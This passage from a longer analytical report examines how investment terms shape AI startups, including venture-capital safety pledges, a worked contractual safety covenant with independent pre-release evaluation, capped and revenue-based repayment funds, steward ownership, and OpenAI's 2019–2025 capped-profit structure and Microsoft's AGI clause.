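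The signatories made five promises:

- to secure support for responsible AI within the company, including internal governance;
- to be suitably transparent and keep records;
- to forecast risks and benefits;
- to audit and test products for safety;
- to keep making improvements.

A longer protocol explained how a startup might organise a responsible-AI team or run safety tests. The Commerce Department commented on the drafts but took on no role in enforcing them. President Biden's executive order of the previous month planned mandatory evaluations only for the most powerful models, so the commitments were aimed at the thousands of startups it did not cover. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* reported that the organisers also hoped to head off government regulation, which some investors feared would reduce their returns.

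Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview* had described the planned protocol as an "accountability mechanism", but the protocol contained no penalty. The group's director, Gaurab Bansal, hoped that founders and investors would each check whether the other side kept its word, but this check is weak when both sides gain from an early launch.

The pledge still met fierce opposition. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023) reported that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, responded "Absolutely not". Some founders cancelled meetings with signatories, according to PYMNTS (2023). They feared that such statements would hurt open-source research and encourage regulation that favoured large companies. Others doubted that venture investors knew how to audit an AI model. Taneja replied that he supported open source and that a company's internal governance was different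 from regulation.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected to the promise to test products to "ensure" their safety. He argued that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model and that trying to do so would probably make things worse. This is an objection to the wording more than to testing, because a company can promise to run a specific test and show someone the result without guaranteeing that the product is safe.

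A month after the launch, Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) reported on 12 leading US venture firms and startup accelerators. Only three mentioned a public commitment to considering responsible technology when they invest, and only one mentioned an explicit commitment to human rights.

A $500,000 grant from the Ford Foundation supports Responsible Innovation Labs until December 2026. But it has turned toward coaching founders and running events, and the posts listed in its newsletter during 2024 and 2025 included two on the US elections and none on whether signatories had kept their promises. Other groups have taken up the work. In December 2025, Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) announced new material for investors, prepared with two networks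 of venture firms. UK Private Capital (2026) cited a survey in which 73% of venture investors expected companies with stronger responsible-AI practices to do better financially. But only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as good, and fewer than half covered the subject at all when investigating a company.

### Ethics clauses that reached signed contracts

Venture firms have put some social promises into binding contracts. Adoption was widest in Europe, where German investors and Leaders for Climate Action (LFCA), a group of technology founders, wrote a sustainability clause for term sheets and shareholder agreements. According to Acton Capital's *German Venture Capital Firms Introduce Sustainability Clause* (2020), a company must measure its carbon emissions and take steps to cut them, such as choosing trains over flights or switching to green electricity. It must also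 consider paying for climate projects to offset the rest, and include that cost in its budget. More than 20 firms backed the clause at its launch, and LFCA's *VC Sustainability Clause* lists 36 as users.

In August 2020, ten American venture-capital firms started using a "diversity rider", which commits the company and its lead investor to make every effort to bring investors from underrepresented groups into the funding round. Nine months later, Axios' *Venture capital firms invest in "diversity riders"* (2021) reported that more than 50 firms and investors supported it.

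Both clauses spread quickly, though nobody seems to have published a study of whether either one changed what companies did. They are easy to follow, since a startup can measure its emissions or offer someone a small part of a funding round without changing its product. A duty to postpone a launch could cost far more, so the popularity of these clauses is weak evidence of how investors would receive such a duty.

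The best evidence on contractual promises comes from impact funds, which pursue a social goal alongside profit. In *Contracts with (Social) benefits*, Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues (2021) studied 96 contracts between such funds and their companies. In 43% of them, the fund could veto departures from the company's business plan, which can protect a social goal written into the plan, such as hiring people with criminal records. Other protections were less common. 20% of the contracts provided for measuring the social benefit, 3% preserved the company's mission after the fund sold its stake, and 2% tied anyone's pay to the benefit. The contracts came from only 15 funds, which had volunteered them, and the data don't show whether the terms worked.

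The low figure for pay is surprising, because economic theory predicts that people neglect an unrewarded task when they are paid only for a competing one. This problem disappears when pursuing profit also serves the social goal. A clean-energy company has to survive financially to cut any pollution, so rewarding profit also rewards the social goal. But a company that hires people with criminal records might make just as much money, or more, if it stopped. Safety testing can resemble either case, because it helps profits when customers demand it and hurts them when a rival may launch first.

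Tucker (2020), in *Contracts with (Social) Benefits*, suggests that the funds relied on oversight instead because nobody knows at signing which opportunities to do good will turn up. The contracts therefore gave investors information and a voice in later decisions, and four-fifths of the company contracts guaranteed the fund a board seat. AI safety poses the same difficulty, since a list of dangers written today may omit one that matters in two years. A safety covenant therefore has to set a procedure and leave some judgements for later.

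### A worked safety covenant

Suppose the example company's product is a general-purpose AI model, and the main worry is that criminals could use it to break into computer networks. The investor who is paying $20m for a fifth of the company might ask for this clause:

1. Before anyone outside the company can use a new model, the company will run the hacking test in Schedule A on its most capable version. A model that completes at least half the tasks without human help is a "covered model".
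2. The evaluator named in Schedule B, who holds no shares in the company and has no financial ties to its shareholders, may repeat the test and will have up to 60 days to examine a covered model's safeguards. The company will pay a fixed fee in advance.
3. The company will not release or license a covered model until the evaluator has given the board a written report on how well the safeguards withstand the attacks in Schedule C.
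4. The company will give the investor 30 days' notice of any release. The investor may ask a court to stop a release that would break this agreement.

The trigger refers to the most capable version because a company could otherwise stay below the threshold by testing a weakened one. The evaluator has the right to repeat the test for the same reason. If the parties expect the test to become outdated, they can let the evaluator replace tasks within agreed limits. They should also name a substitute evaluator, because the company could go bankrupt if the first one never delivers its report.

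The third clause requires an assessment but doesn't require the model to pass it. The board could release the model the day after reading a damning report, but it could no longer say it hadn't known of the danger, and people injured by the product might later use the report in court. A stricter version would forbid release until the evaluator found the safeguards adequate. Most founders would resist that because it would give an outsider power over the company's main source of income. Neither version covers use of the model inside the company. The ban on licensing would apply to part of a deal like Inflection's, but it couldn't stop the staff from leaving.

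A precise clause like this is easier to enforce than a general duty. The Chancery Lane Project's *Climate and nature impact investing terms*, a set of free model clauses, requires the parties to ensure that the company develops its business responsibly and sustainably. Whether a company has done so is much more open to reasonable dispute than whether a report arrived before a release.

### A veto, staged funding or a lawsuit

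The investor could ask for a veto instead of the right to go to court. The charter's protective provisions would then require the investor's consent to release a covered model without a report. An action that breaches such a provision is void. That works well against an unauthorised issue of shares, because a court can treat the shares as if they never existed, but a court can't undo the release of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The veto is useful only if the investor acts before the release, and the investor may not want to. In the launch example, it would gain $12m on average by waiving its veto.

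Staged funding seems to put more pressure on the company. The investor pays $10m at the start and the other $10m once the evaluator has reported. One of The Chancery Lane Project's clauses similarly withholds the first payment until the company has adopted sustainability goals that satisfy the investor and put a director in charge of them. Lawyers could start from NVCA's new optional provisions for staged rounds. Foley & Lardner report that instalments tied to milestones are spreading from late-stage life sciences to younger technology companies, and that disputes have increased with them. The firm advises using milestones that an outsider can verify, and an evaluator's report meets that description.

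The difficulty is that an investor who withholds money also gives up shares. Suppose each instalment buys one million shares at $10, and founders and employees own eight million. If the company launches early and the investor refuses the second instalment, it ends up with one-ninth of the company instead of a fifth. Its position before anyone knows how the launch will turn out is as follows, assuming that the missing $10m doesn't affect the company's chances:

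| What happens | Investor's expected payout | Investor pays | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company waits for the report | $88m | $20m | $68m |
| Company launches early, investor withholds $10m | $56m | $10m | $46m |
| Company launches early, investor pays anyway | $100m | $20m | $80m |

Once the company has decided to launch, the investor would lose $34m on average by carrying out its threat. The founders can work this out too, and they might even welcome a refusal, since it would leave them and their employees with eight-ninths of the company. The threat works only if the company can't reach its launch without the money, or if the investor cares about something other than profit.

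The investor's remaining option is a lawsuit. Courts normally award damages for the loss that a broken contract caused, but the investor can't show a loss here because the early launch raised the expected value of its shares. The contract could instead fix a sum for the company to pay if it launches early. Launching early raises the shareholders' combined expected payout by $60m, but the company has a 90% chance of ending up worthless and unable to pay. To deter an early launch, the sum owed if the company succeeds would therefore have to exceed $600m. A court would probably treat that as an unenforceable penalty, especially when the investor had put in $20m and lost nothing.

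A court order that stops the release is more promising because it doesn't depend on calculating a loss and it comes before the harm. The parties can state in the contract that money would not repair the damage from a breach, which Delaware courts often accept as grounds for an order. The 30 days' notice gives the investor time to apply. But, as with a veto, this protection works only if the investor is willing to use it.

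### What Delaware's section 122(18) permits

A safety covenant restricts what a company's board may decide. In early 2024, a Delaware court ruling involving the investment bank Moelis cast doubt on contracts that required a shareholder's approval for a long list of board decisions. The judge thought such sweeping limits belonged in the charter. Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to its corporation law to allow such contracts.

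The section lets a company make a contract with a current or future shareholder in which it promises to take certain actions, to avoid others, or to first get consent from someone, who need not be a shareholder. In return, the company must receive at least the minimum benefit its board sets. The worked covenant fits this description, so the company could sign it without amending its charter. But a court won't enforce a term that conflicts with the charter or that Delaware law would not allow in a charter.

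Directors also owe duties to the company and its shareholders, both when they sign the contract and when they decide whether to honour it. Signing is easy to defend if the investor would otherwise have kept its $20m. The later decision is harder, because directors of an ordinary corporation might reason that breaking the promise would add $60m to the shares' expected value and cost almost nothing in damages. Their duties to shareholders wouldn't excuse the company from its contract, but they could make a breach look like the responsible choice. An order to stop the release removes the option to breach.

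The directors could also reasonably keep the promise, arguing that a company known for breaking contracts will struggle to raise money. In a PBC, they could add that keeping it protects the public.

### Who should hold the right to enforce

All three remedies fail if the person entitled to use them prefers an early launch. Different payout terms, such as the 3x liquidation preference in the launch example, could give the investor a financial reason to enforce the covenant, but few founders would accept them.

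Funds that specialise in AI safety seem better suited to the task. They tend to differ from other funds in the companies they choose, such as makers of testing and monitoring tools, and none appears to have published a term sheet with a safety covenant. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup programme Y Combinator, launched the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund in 2025. It offered money through a SAFE, a standard short contract for very young companies that gives the investor a right to shares in a later round. A SAFE normally carries no board seat or veto, so a fund that relies on it has less power over a launch than the investor in the example. Safety funds may negotiate private side agreements, but founders and other investors can't see those terms to copy them.

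A venture fund's backers could push it to enforce safety covenants more strictly. Geczy and colleagues found that, among impact funds aiming for market returns, those with more specific social duties to their backers also put more social terms into their contracts with companies. A foundation or pension fund that invests in a venture fund could likewise require it to seek safety covenants and report every waiver, which would give the fund's managers something to lose by waiving a covenant.

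The company could also give the right of enforcement to someone with no interest in the launch. It might sell a single share to a safety nonprofit, making it a shareholder under section 122(18), and add it as a party to the covenant. The contract would require the nonprofit's consent to any waiver of the third clause. An organisation with one share in ten million would not have the investor's $12m incentive to waive it. The nonprofit could also choose the evaluator, which might otherwise go easy on a client that could hire it again.

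This arrangement has two drawbacks. The nonprofit needs money for lawyers, which the company could pay into a separate account when it signs. The nonprofit may also be too cautious, because it bears none of the losses from a delay. The example covenant limits that risk, because the nonprofit can insist on a report but not on the report's quality.

A later investor might still refuse to fund the company unless the nonprofit gives up its right. The nonprofit would then have to agree or risk the company failing, and a less careful competitor might then hire the company's staff. If the board reads an alarming report and releases the model anyway, the nonprofit can do nothing, whereas trustees who elect directors, as Anthropic's do, could at least replace some of them.

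## Capped, redeemable and trust-held equity outside the frontier AI companies

Even with a well-enforced safety covenant, a venture investor still depends on a sale or a stock-market listing for a return. Some founders and small funds have tried to end that dependence by having companies repay investors out of revenue or profit, often up to an agreed limit. In some of these companies, nobody can buy a controlling vote. Most of the companies were small and none trained frontier AI models, but in 2023 a nonprofit proposed similar terms for companies that develop powerful technology.

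### The CI Corporation

Divya Siddarth, Saffron Huang and Jasmine Wang launched the Collective Intelligence Project in February 2023 to design new ways for the public to govern technology. In its founding paper, the project argued that venture-funded startups had become the default way to develop transformative technology and were a dangerous choice for projects that affect a whole society. It planned to pilot first a "CI (collective intelligence) Corporation", which would cap investors' returns. The founders hoped several new structures would be in use within 18 months.

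*Building The CI Corporation*, an early brief from the Collective Intelligence Project, argues that venture funds prefer software companies that own few physical assets and can grow quickly, which leaves hardware, science, infrastructure and public goods short of money. This matters because investors put $612bn into venture deals worldwide in 2021, and governments and charities have copied their methods. The brief's objection to what investors expect in return still stands, but its point about hardware no longer fits AI well, since AI companies now receive most US venture money and spend much of it on computing.

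The brief lists eleven alternatives and scores each for readiness, from 1 (least ready) to 9.

| Score | Models |
|---|---|
| 9 | Worker and stakeholder equity; cooperatives; crowdfunding; B Corp certification and benefit corporations; traditional nonprofits |
| 7 | Token distribution by blockchain projects; perpetual purpose trusts; foundation ownership |
| 3 | "Exit to community", in which a startup passes to its users, workers or other stakeholders |
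| 2 | Capped returns; windfall commitments |

The brief doesn't explain its individual scores, and a 2 for capped returns looks low. Indie.vc, a small American fund, had already used capped repayments for years, and OpenAI had capped its investors' returns in 2019. But the brief's version went further than Indie.vc's, because the company would agree to buy back every share it issued, including the founders', at a set price.

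The pilot seems never to have taken place. The Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 pilots, described in its *Alignment Assemblies* (2023), were public consultations on how AI should behave. Neither its *2024 Annual Report* (2024) nor its review of the following year, *Democracy and AI* (2025), mentions a CI Corporation or any test of capped returns.

The Collective Intelligence Project returned to the ownership of AI companies in October 2024 with *Shared Code*, which Siddarth wrote with Nathan Schneider and Joal Stein. The essay recommends giving employees and the public a say in major decisions. One model is the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which created employee shares with ten times the usual votes when it went public in 2021. The essay also suggests giving a council of experts and ordinary citizens a seat on an AI company's board. It warns that employees may not act in the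 public interest when a few of them stand to become very rich.

*Shared Code* recommends protecting a company's mission with a perpetual purpose trust, which holds the company's shares for a stated purpose instead of for named people. It also acknowledges that a company owned this way usually needs positive cash flow before it can take on debt or outside equity, and in 2024 the frontier AI companies generally had none. Investors were also wary of the structure, and a company that waited too long might be unable to adopt it without upsetting powerful shareholders.

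### Shares with an agreed buyback price

Redeemable equity contracts usually set the buyback price as a multiple of the amount invested. Their effect depends on who has the right to require the buyback.

Suppose an investor pays $1m for 10% of a startup, and the contract sets a buyback price of $3m after seven years. If the company alone can force the buyback, it will do so when the stake is worth more than $3m and decline when it is worth less, so the investor's return is capped but the investor has no protection against a loss. If the investor alone can force it, as under the standard redemption clause, the investor will keep a stake worth $20m but demand $3m for one worth $500,000. This protects the investor without capping its return, although a company worth $5m would struggle to find $3m and might not be allowed to pay it. The investor's return is fixed at three times its money only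 if the buyback binds both sides and the company can pay.

Young companies find it hard to make a single large payment, so the funds that tried buybacks usually collected the money in instalments that rose and fell with each company's income.

### Repayment from revenue

Indie.vc published its contracts for other investors to copy. Under the third version, from 2019, the startup sells the fund a right to a percentage of the company. After an agreed number of months, the startup begins paying the fund a fixed share of its gross revenue every month. The payments stop when they total three times the investment, by which point they have reduced the fund's stake by nine-tenths. A fund that started with 10% would give up three percentage points each time it received the amount it had invested, and would keep the last 1% permanently. The founders can pay faster.

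If an investor puts in $1m with a 3x cap and the company pays 5% of its revenue, the company must take in $60m in total revenue to pay the investor the full $3m. The table assumes that the company has $2m of revenue in the first year and pays the investor at the end of each year, starting with the first.

| Revenue growth per year | Year in which repayment ends | Investor's annual return |
|---|---|---|
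| 10% | 15th | 14% |
| 30% | 9th | 20% |
| 100% | 5th | 32% |

The investor makes the same $2m profit in all three cases, but a venture fund with a ten-year life could not wait for the slowest company to finish. The fastest company has revenue of $32m in its fifth year. If a buyer then offered $200m, an ordinary shareholder with 10% would collect $20m. Indie.vc would receive $2m for its remaining 1%, on top of the $3m it had already received.

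However, the 3x limit applies only to the monthly payments, not to the fund's total return. If the company is sold before it has finished repaying, the fund takes its remaining percentage of the price or the unredeemed part of its original investment, whichever is greater. An early sale at a very high price could earn the fund 20 times its money. If the company raises a preferred round above an agreed size, the remaining percentage converts to preferred stock. Indie.vc offered these terms to founders who might later decide to pursue a large venture-backed success.

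Some of the contract's protections resemble those of a loan. A company that misses two payments in a row, or three in a year, may have to pay the whole 3x at once. It also cannot sell important assets while it is still repaying, or license them unless the licensee takes over the payments on the revenue they produce. The licensing restriction would have applied to the kind of licence that Microsoft, Amazon and Google bought when they hired the leaders of AI startups.

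Indie.vc's version is one of many. Austin Robey, whose cooperative, Ampled, drew up its own terms with a law school clinic, says revenue-based repayments are usually capped at 1.35 to 4 times the investment. These terms appeal to cooperatives because they can raise money without selling votes to outsiders.

### Repayment from profit

A company that owes investors a share of revenue must pay them even when it is losing money. Calm Company Fund, which Tyler Tringas started in 2019 as Earnest Capital, asked for a share of profit instead. Its *Shared Earnings Agreement* adds founders' salaries back to a company's net income, so that founders cannot avoid payment by raising their own pay. The fund receives a percentage of the part of that total above an agreed amount per founder.

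Suppose a company's only founder draws a salary of $150,000, and net income is $250,000. Under the contract, the founder's earnings are $400,000. If the fund is entitled to 20% of earnings above $200,000, it gets $40,000 that year. If the founder spent the $250,000 on new staff, the fund would get nothing and the company would not be in default.

These payments are also capped, and the fund can again receive more than the cap if the company is sold or raises a later round. The agreement lets the fund send an observer to board meetings but not appoint a director. Founders therefore decide when to take profits and could leave the fund waiting indefinitely, but if they want dividends for themselves, they have to pay the fund too.

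### Steward ownership

Unlike buybacks and profit shares, which change how investors get their money, steward ownership limits who can hold a company's voting shares. People who work in the company, or a trust or foundation, hold these shares and cannot sell them for private gain. Outside investors hold shares or loans that carry a financial return but no control. Bosch and Novo Nordisk are established examples of foundation-owned companies.

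Setting up a foundation is often expensive. House of Beautiful Business describes a cheaper method from the Purpose Foundation, which promotes steward ownership. The company gives the foundation a "golden share" with 1% of the votes and a veto it can use to stop later owners from undoing the arrangement. Thomas (2022), in *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*, argues that few businesses with a social mission have grown large because neither managers nor investors have legal assurance that the other will pursue both profit and purpose. A golden share provides part of that assurance by removing some decisions from both parties' control.

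The holder of a golden share is a mission steward, usually with a narrow role. A veto over selling the company would not let the Purpose Foundation delay an unsafe product. To give the foundation that power, an AI company would have to let it block the release of untested models, and the foundation would need people able to judge the tests.

Sharetribe, a Finnish company whose software lets customers build online marketplaces, adopted a golden share in 2018, according to a case study by Purpose. Its founders had considered raising more investment the year before. One of them, Juho Makkonen, told Sifted that companies that raise a lot of venture capital can lose control and be pressured to act against their purpose. Sharetribe instead offered shares to the public and passed its minimum target of €500,000 within 48 hours, according to FF News' *This tech startup raises funding without ever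 planning to exit*. Only active team members could hold voting shares, and investors were to receive capped returns from profits over the next ten years. Once investors and founders reach their caps, all further profit goes to the company's mission.

The sum was small and the company had been operating for several years, but the investment shows that some investors will buy non-voting shares with no prospect of a sale.

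### Indie.vc loses its backers

Indie.vc was the best known of the funds that tried capped repayment. According to Axios' *Venture capital platform Indie.vc is shutting down* (2021), the venture firm O'Reilly AlphaTech Ventures started it as a pilot in 2015, using money from an $85m fund, and it invested in nearly 40 companies. Their revenue rose by an average of 100% in 12 months and 300% in 24, according to The Hustle's *Indie.vc shut down, but its vision for venture capital lives on*.

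When the firm announced that its fourth fund would concentrate on this model, about 80% of its investors dropped out, and it raised only $25m. It could not raise a fifth, and Indie.vc closed in March 2021. Axios reported two objections from the backers. The companies raised new rounds more slowly than other startups, so the fund had fewer occasions to mark up its stakes. The contract also mixed debt and equity, while institutions tend to allocate separate sums to each. Meanwhile, the backers' other venture funds were producing billion-dollar companies.

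In a closing statement quoted by Silicon Florist (2021), Bryce Roberts, who ran Indie.vc, predicted that within four or five years its companies would match the firm's earlier funds, which had returned more than five times their investors' money after costs. That period has passed, but Roberts does not seem to have published the result. Fast revenue growth alone does not show whether the fund did well, because a very small company may grow quickly and still make only small repayments.

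Roberts revived Indie.vc as an independent fund in 2023, without the terms that had made it unusual. The fund offers startups between $250,000 and $2m for ordinary shares or a SAFE, with "No fancy terms, paybacks, or earn outs" (Indie.vc, *Why Indie exists*). It still looks for founders who want to raise little money and become profitable early, but it will normally profit from them as other venture funds do. It will consider an unusual structure if a founder asks for one.

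### Calm Company Fund runs out of money for staff

Tringas (2024) reported in *Five Years In* that Calm Company Fund had raised four funds, had about $20m under management and had invested in 77 companies. Only four had shut down, and they accounted for 6% of the money invested by the three fully invested funds. Another four had been sold, and 12 were profitable enough to share earnings. The founder of the first company it backed had taken $1m in dividends and paid the fund $300,000.

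The two oldest funds had returned about half of their investors' money. This was sooner than promised, as Tringas had told investors to expect nothing for five years, but the funds were still far from a cash profit. The low failure rate is hard to compare with other funds' because most of the companies had received their investment only a year or two earlier, and a small company with low costs can survive for a long time without growing. Tringas wrote that more of the companies than expected had stalled at monthly revenue of $20,000 to $50,000.

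The contract also made it hard for founders to work out how much of their company they would own, because repayments reduced the fund's stake, and other investors needed time to understand the terms. The fund moved most new deals to a SAFE with a short side letter about sharing profits. The letter lapsed if the company later sold shares at a fixed price.

Four months after that mostly positive review, the fund stopped investing. In *Calm Company Fund is taking a break*, Tringas (2024) concluded that the investment idea worked but running the fund as a business did not. Management fees were roughly 10% to 15% of the money raised, or $2m to $3m on $20m, and had to last for the life of the funds. Tringas thought the work needed eight to ten people, and that paying them would take funds of $50m to $100m. Only large institutions could invest that much, and they first wanted to see large cash returns,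 which such early-stage companies could not produce for years.

The closure became permanent in December 2024. Tringas (2024), in *Code & Concrete*, blamed continued indifference from institutions and a long lawsuit with a former partner in an event series. Tringas also gave a new reason, that AI coding tools had made founders so productive that many would no longer need outside money to hire their first few employees, the need the fund had set out to meet.

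Both funds' managers had an interest in blaming their backers rather than their investments, but their accounts are consistent with the sums they raised. Neither fund closed because its companies had collapsed, though neither had yet shown that capped or shared earnings could match ordinary venture returns.

### Investors that can wait longer

Purpose, the network behind the golden share, avoided one of these problems by giving its investment vehicle, Purpose Ventures, no end date. Purpose Ventures backs young steward-owned companies in Europe and the United States and takes no voting stock. Most of its investments have a fixed rate of return or a fixed multiple, which the company pays through a revenue share, a subordinated loan or the redemption of non-voting preferred shares. Purpose's *Steward-Ownership Aligned Financing* adds that a cap can also depend on time or milestones. Purpose's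 *Investment* describes a sister vehicle that helps mature companies buy out their founders and early investors. These descriptions give no overall returns for either vehicle, so they are stronger evidence that the terms are workable than that they are profitable for investors.

Established companies can raise more on such terms. Apis & Heritage launched a $58m fund in 2021, nearly three times what Calm Company Fund managed across its four funds. *Apis & Heritage Legacy Fund I* (Hoover, 2026) explains that the fund lends money for employee buyouts of companies in essential industries, where many of the workers earn hourly wages. In these buyouts, a trust acquires the company on behalf of its workers. A lender can use years of accounts to judge whether an established company's future profits will cover the debt, which isn't possible for a startup without a product.

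### AI founders who avoided venture capital

Some AI founders would welcome an alternative to venture capital. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American AI startups, in fields such as healthcare, fitness and business analytics. Several said that everyone tells founders to take venture capital, and six were hesitant about it.

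They worried that investors' financial goals would conflict with their own long-term plans for the business or product. One pointed out that AI products need specialised staff, expensive data labelling and constant monitoring. Investors who judged an AI company like an ordinary software company might set deadlines that undermined this work. One founder recalled investors at a previous startup who wanted publicity to raise the next round at a higher price, when the business needed to grow slowly. The same founder compared venture capital to rocket fuel and thought very few businesses needed it.

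The interviews also suggest how financial pressure can affect product quality. One founder would change how the company measured accuracy because outsiders wanted to see a figure above 90%, whatever it meant. Another trained a medical model on more varied data so that it would work for more patients, but the model then looked worse than competitors' models tested on easier data. Investors dismissed two founders' scientific presentations as "science projects" or "high school projects". Customers also applied some of this pressure, so different investment terms would have removed only part of it.

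Five of the 23 had used crowdfunding, which they liked because small investors have little direct control over the company. Others relied on revenue, grants, loans or wealthy individuals. But seven had pursued venture capital, and some of them valued the investors' advice and contacts. These numbers don't measure how common each view is, because Winecoff and Watkins sought out more founders with experience of crowdfunding and venture capital as the study went on. The interviews also predate the boom in large language models, and most of the startups had raised far less than a frontier AI company needs.

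### Early revenue and heavy spending

An AI startup that sells a specialised product built on somebody else's model could use a revenue or profit share, because it may have paying customers within months and need only enough money to hire a few people. Indie.vc now hopes to back the first company to reach $100m in revenue with fewer than ten employees. But Tringas found that a company that can grow with so few people may not want an investor.

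Revenue sharing suits such a company only if its margins are wide enough. Suppose that out of every $100 in sales, a startup pays $50 to its cloud and model suppliers and $40 for staff and other costs. A 5% revenue share would take $5 of the remaining $10. A profit share is safer for the company because it shrinks when suppliers raise their prices. Competition is another problem, since much of the AI market is crowded with venture-backed rivals. Calm Company Fund kept its failure rate low partly by avoiding such markets.

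These forms make it easier to postpone a launch. A company with no sales owes nothing under a revenue share, so a long period of testing would not put it in default. If the fastest-growing company in the table spent two years on tests before its first sale, the investor would still receive $3m, but the investor's annual return would fall from 32% to about 20%. The investor would prefer an earlier launch, though Indie.vc's contract gives it no vote with which to demand one. A true cap could also change how the investor weighs a cautious launch against a risky one.

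Repaying investors out of income hardly works for a company that must spend heavily for years before it earns anything. Thinking Machines raised $2bn in its first round. If those investors had agreed to a 3x cap and a 5% revenue share, the company would need $120bn of revenue to repay them in full, and every payment would reduce what it could spend on computing. A fixed buyback date would be worse, because payment would be due whether or not the company had any revenue.

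Repeated fundraising also makes a cap hard to keep. Under both Indie.vc's contract and Calm Company Fund's later side letter, ordinary shares can replace the unusual terms when the company raises a priced round. A startup that needs new money every year would probably raise such a round before making any repayments. To keep a cap, it would have to persuade the investors in each new round to accept one too.

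A company does not need early revenue to put its votes under steward ownership. It could give a trust or foundation a veto on the day it incorporates, using almost no cash, and sell investors non-voting shares with no cap on their value. If the trust refused every sale of the company, those investors could get their money out only through a listing or by finding another buyer for their shares. A company that spends for a decade before making a profit would need many investors willing to accept that.

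## OpenAI's capped returns, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI found investors who would accept a limited return from a company they did not control. Microsoft alone invested about $13bn on those terms. The arrangement began in 2019 and ended in October 2025, when OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares.

### The 2019 design

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By early 2019, its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing, and they knew of no legal form that would let them raise the money and still serve the mission. In March, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP.

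The company was a limited partnership. Investors and employees held rights to a share of the profits, and the nonprofit controlled the partnership as general partner. Each investor negotiated a cap on returns in advance, and any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their money, so someone who put in $1m could receive at most $100m. It expected later investors to get lower multiples because they would take less risk.

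The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on payouts or other decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Under the charter, for example, OpenAI was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, even if investors then received nothing.

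This gave the nonprofit much more power than the golden share at Sharetribe gave the Purpose Foundation. But the nonprofit was not a mission steward in the strict sense, because it owned the profits above the caps, a potentially enormous financial stake.

OpenAI warned in the same announcement that it might change the structure as the world changed. It later moved the business into a limited liability company, OpenAI Global, which the nonprofit controlled through intermediate entities.

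### How high the caps were

For years, the first-round multiple was the only cap OpenAI had announced. Microsoft, which was not part of that round, agreed to invest $1bn in July 2019. OpenAI said then that later investors would have different caps but declined to disclose Microsoft's, according to Fortune (2019). Press rumours cited by Weiss put it at 20x. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects other details. In 2021, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the cap was by then in "single digits". In 2023, the press reported that the caps would also grow by 20% a year, but OpenAI did not acknowledge this.

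Much more became public in 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, went to trial. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a memo that Microsoft's board received in January 2023. The memo listed a "target redemption amount" for Microsoft of $92bn on its $13bn investment, or about seven times its money. The target would rise with inflation and, from 2025, by a further 20% a year until OpenAI had paid it. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives the same starting figure. The 2023 press reports were therefore right about Microsoft's cap. Ignoring inflation, four 20% increases would raise the target to $191bn, and ten would raise it to $570bn.

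David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would have to generate $275bn to pay every holder's target, including the nonprofit's. The nonprofit's target was $6.08bn, about 2% of the total and 100 times the $60.8m value placed on the intellectual property it had contributed, although it would also own whatever remained after the $275bn. Schizer objected that the yearly increases would come out of that remainder. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that Microsoft had taken a real risk and could have ended up with nothing, or less than nothing.

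In July 2019, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and therefore not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Her comments appear in court documents described by GeekWire, a technology news site.

Until 2025, holders as a group were far from reaching the caps. Investors valued all of OpenAI at roughly $86bn in early 2024, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, less than a third of the $275bn in targets. OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, when it was valued at $500bn and they would probably have cost investors a large sum for the first time.

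### Microsoft's veto and the AGI clause

Microsoft could veto some of OpenAI's decisions, although it never had a voting seat on the board. It sent a non-voting observer for a time and reportedly gave up that role in 2024. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found in the court record, lists "Major Decisions" that needed the approval of partners who had contributed most of the money. These decisions included mergers, payouts to partners and changes to the company's structure. Microsoft's $1bn was 85% of the total, which gave it the veto. Like the protective provisions in an ordinary venture deal, the veto left the nonprofit in charge of the business but unable to reorganise it without its largest investor's consent.

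In return, the nonprofit had an unusual power to withhold the most powerful and perhaps most dangerous systems from an investor that wanted to sell them. OpenAI licensed only its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, and if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would have no commercial right to the systems that followed.

The charter's definition of AGI was too vague to settle a dispute over so much money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, about $100bn in total. Under that definition, Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI could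 pay those investors in full. At the trial, Musk's lawyer said that the 2023 agreement had extended Microsoft's access to AGI itself. That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's website, which in 2024 still described AGI as excluded from all its licences to Microsoft.

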